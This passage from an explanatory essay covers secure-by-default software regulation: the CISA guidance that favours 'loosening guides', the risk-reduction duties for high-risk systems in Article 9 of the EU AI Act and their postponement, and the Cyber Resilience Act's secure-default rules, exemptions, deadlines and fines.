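*Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners in other countries, applies a similar idea to software. It urges makers to ship products that are safe without extra work by the customer. Many makers publish "hardening guides" that list the settings a customer has to change to be secure. The guidance recommends "loosening guides" instead, which explain how to relax a safe product's settings and what risks follow. An operator could still open his database, but he would have to start from the safe setting. This guidance is voluntary too and has no date of application.

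The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has since published its own guide for small and medium-sized firms, the *Secure by Design and Default Playbook* (July 2026).

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes the engineering order a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, which include those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and credit decisions. The European Commission's *Article 9*, as amended in July 2026, requires makers to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, they must add controls for risks they can't eliminate. They must also inform the organisations that use the system and, where appropriate, train them. The remaining risk must be acceptable.

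A maker who could remove a danger through design would therefore have trouble justifying a warning alone. But the article does not require a refusal, and it does require makers to consider the knowledge and training they can expect users to have. A warning that is adequate for a trained hospital technician may not be enough for a small employer.

The article is less clear about unsafe configurations. Makers must evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. But the clause requiring them to adopt measures refers only to the risks of intended use, while the later clause on design refers to all the risks they have identified and evaluated. A maker could argue that the clause on measures does not cover operators who ignore the setup instructions, and a regulator could cite the design clause in reply.

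Article 9 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys, the new date is 2 August 2028. The regulation gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. A separate law now covers machinery, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to it by 2 August 2028.

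Systems already on the market before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. According to the law firm Cooley, the exemption for older systems covers a whole model, so a maker can keep selling new copies of an old design. Most of the software in the earlier examples, such as a personal assistant on a home server, would not normally count as high-risk.

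### Secure defaults under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers far more of that software. It sets security requirements for hardware and software products sold in the European Union, whether or not they contain AI. Depending on the maker's assessment of the risks, a product must come with "a secure by default configuration" and let the user reset it to its original state. It must also protect against unauthorised access, for instance by requiring a login.

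The rule on defaults has one exception, for a tailor-made product whose maker and business customer have agreed otherwise. Sorena's online guide to the Act calls this exception narrow. A database company could not use it for a standard product just because most of its customers find passwords inconvenient.

Some of the requirements protect people other than the maker's customers. For example, products have to minimise their negative effects on the availability of other devices and networks, which is directly relevant to services like the open DNS resolvers in the Delft trials. A maker who considered only its customers' losses would miss this requirement.

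The Act requires safe default settings but allows users to change them. Automatic security updates, for example, must be on by default where appropriate, with a clear and easy way to turn them off. Makers may also let customers weaken other settings, such as for compatibility with older equipment, if the makers assess and explain the risk. A database that by default accepted connections from the whole internet without a password would therefore be hard to defend, even with a prominent warning. One that had safe defaults and printed a warning when the operator opened it to the internet might comply. The Act does not specify what a program must do at that point, although the maker's risk assessment could show that a warning is not enough.

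Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, and products sold before then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. Even for those older products, though, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

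Makers don't yet have all the details. The European Commission published guidance in July 2026, which the law firm Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes as non-binding, although regulators are expected to consult it. The Commission's official timeline, *Cyber Resilience Act*, lists some of the technical standards for 30 October 2027, six weeks before the main requirements take effect. Late standards were one reason for postponing the AI Act's rules.

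The Act will also miss some of the people who create unsafe defaults. Open-source software stewards, such as foundations that support free software for commercial use, don't face its fines. Someone who shares a free container image outside any business is generally not covered. Many of the MongoDB images that Morag found with no password and open on every network address could therefore stay as they are, even if the database's maker follows every rule.
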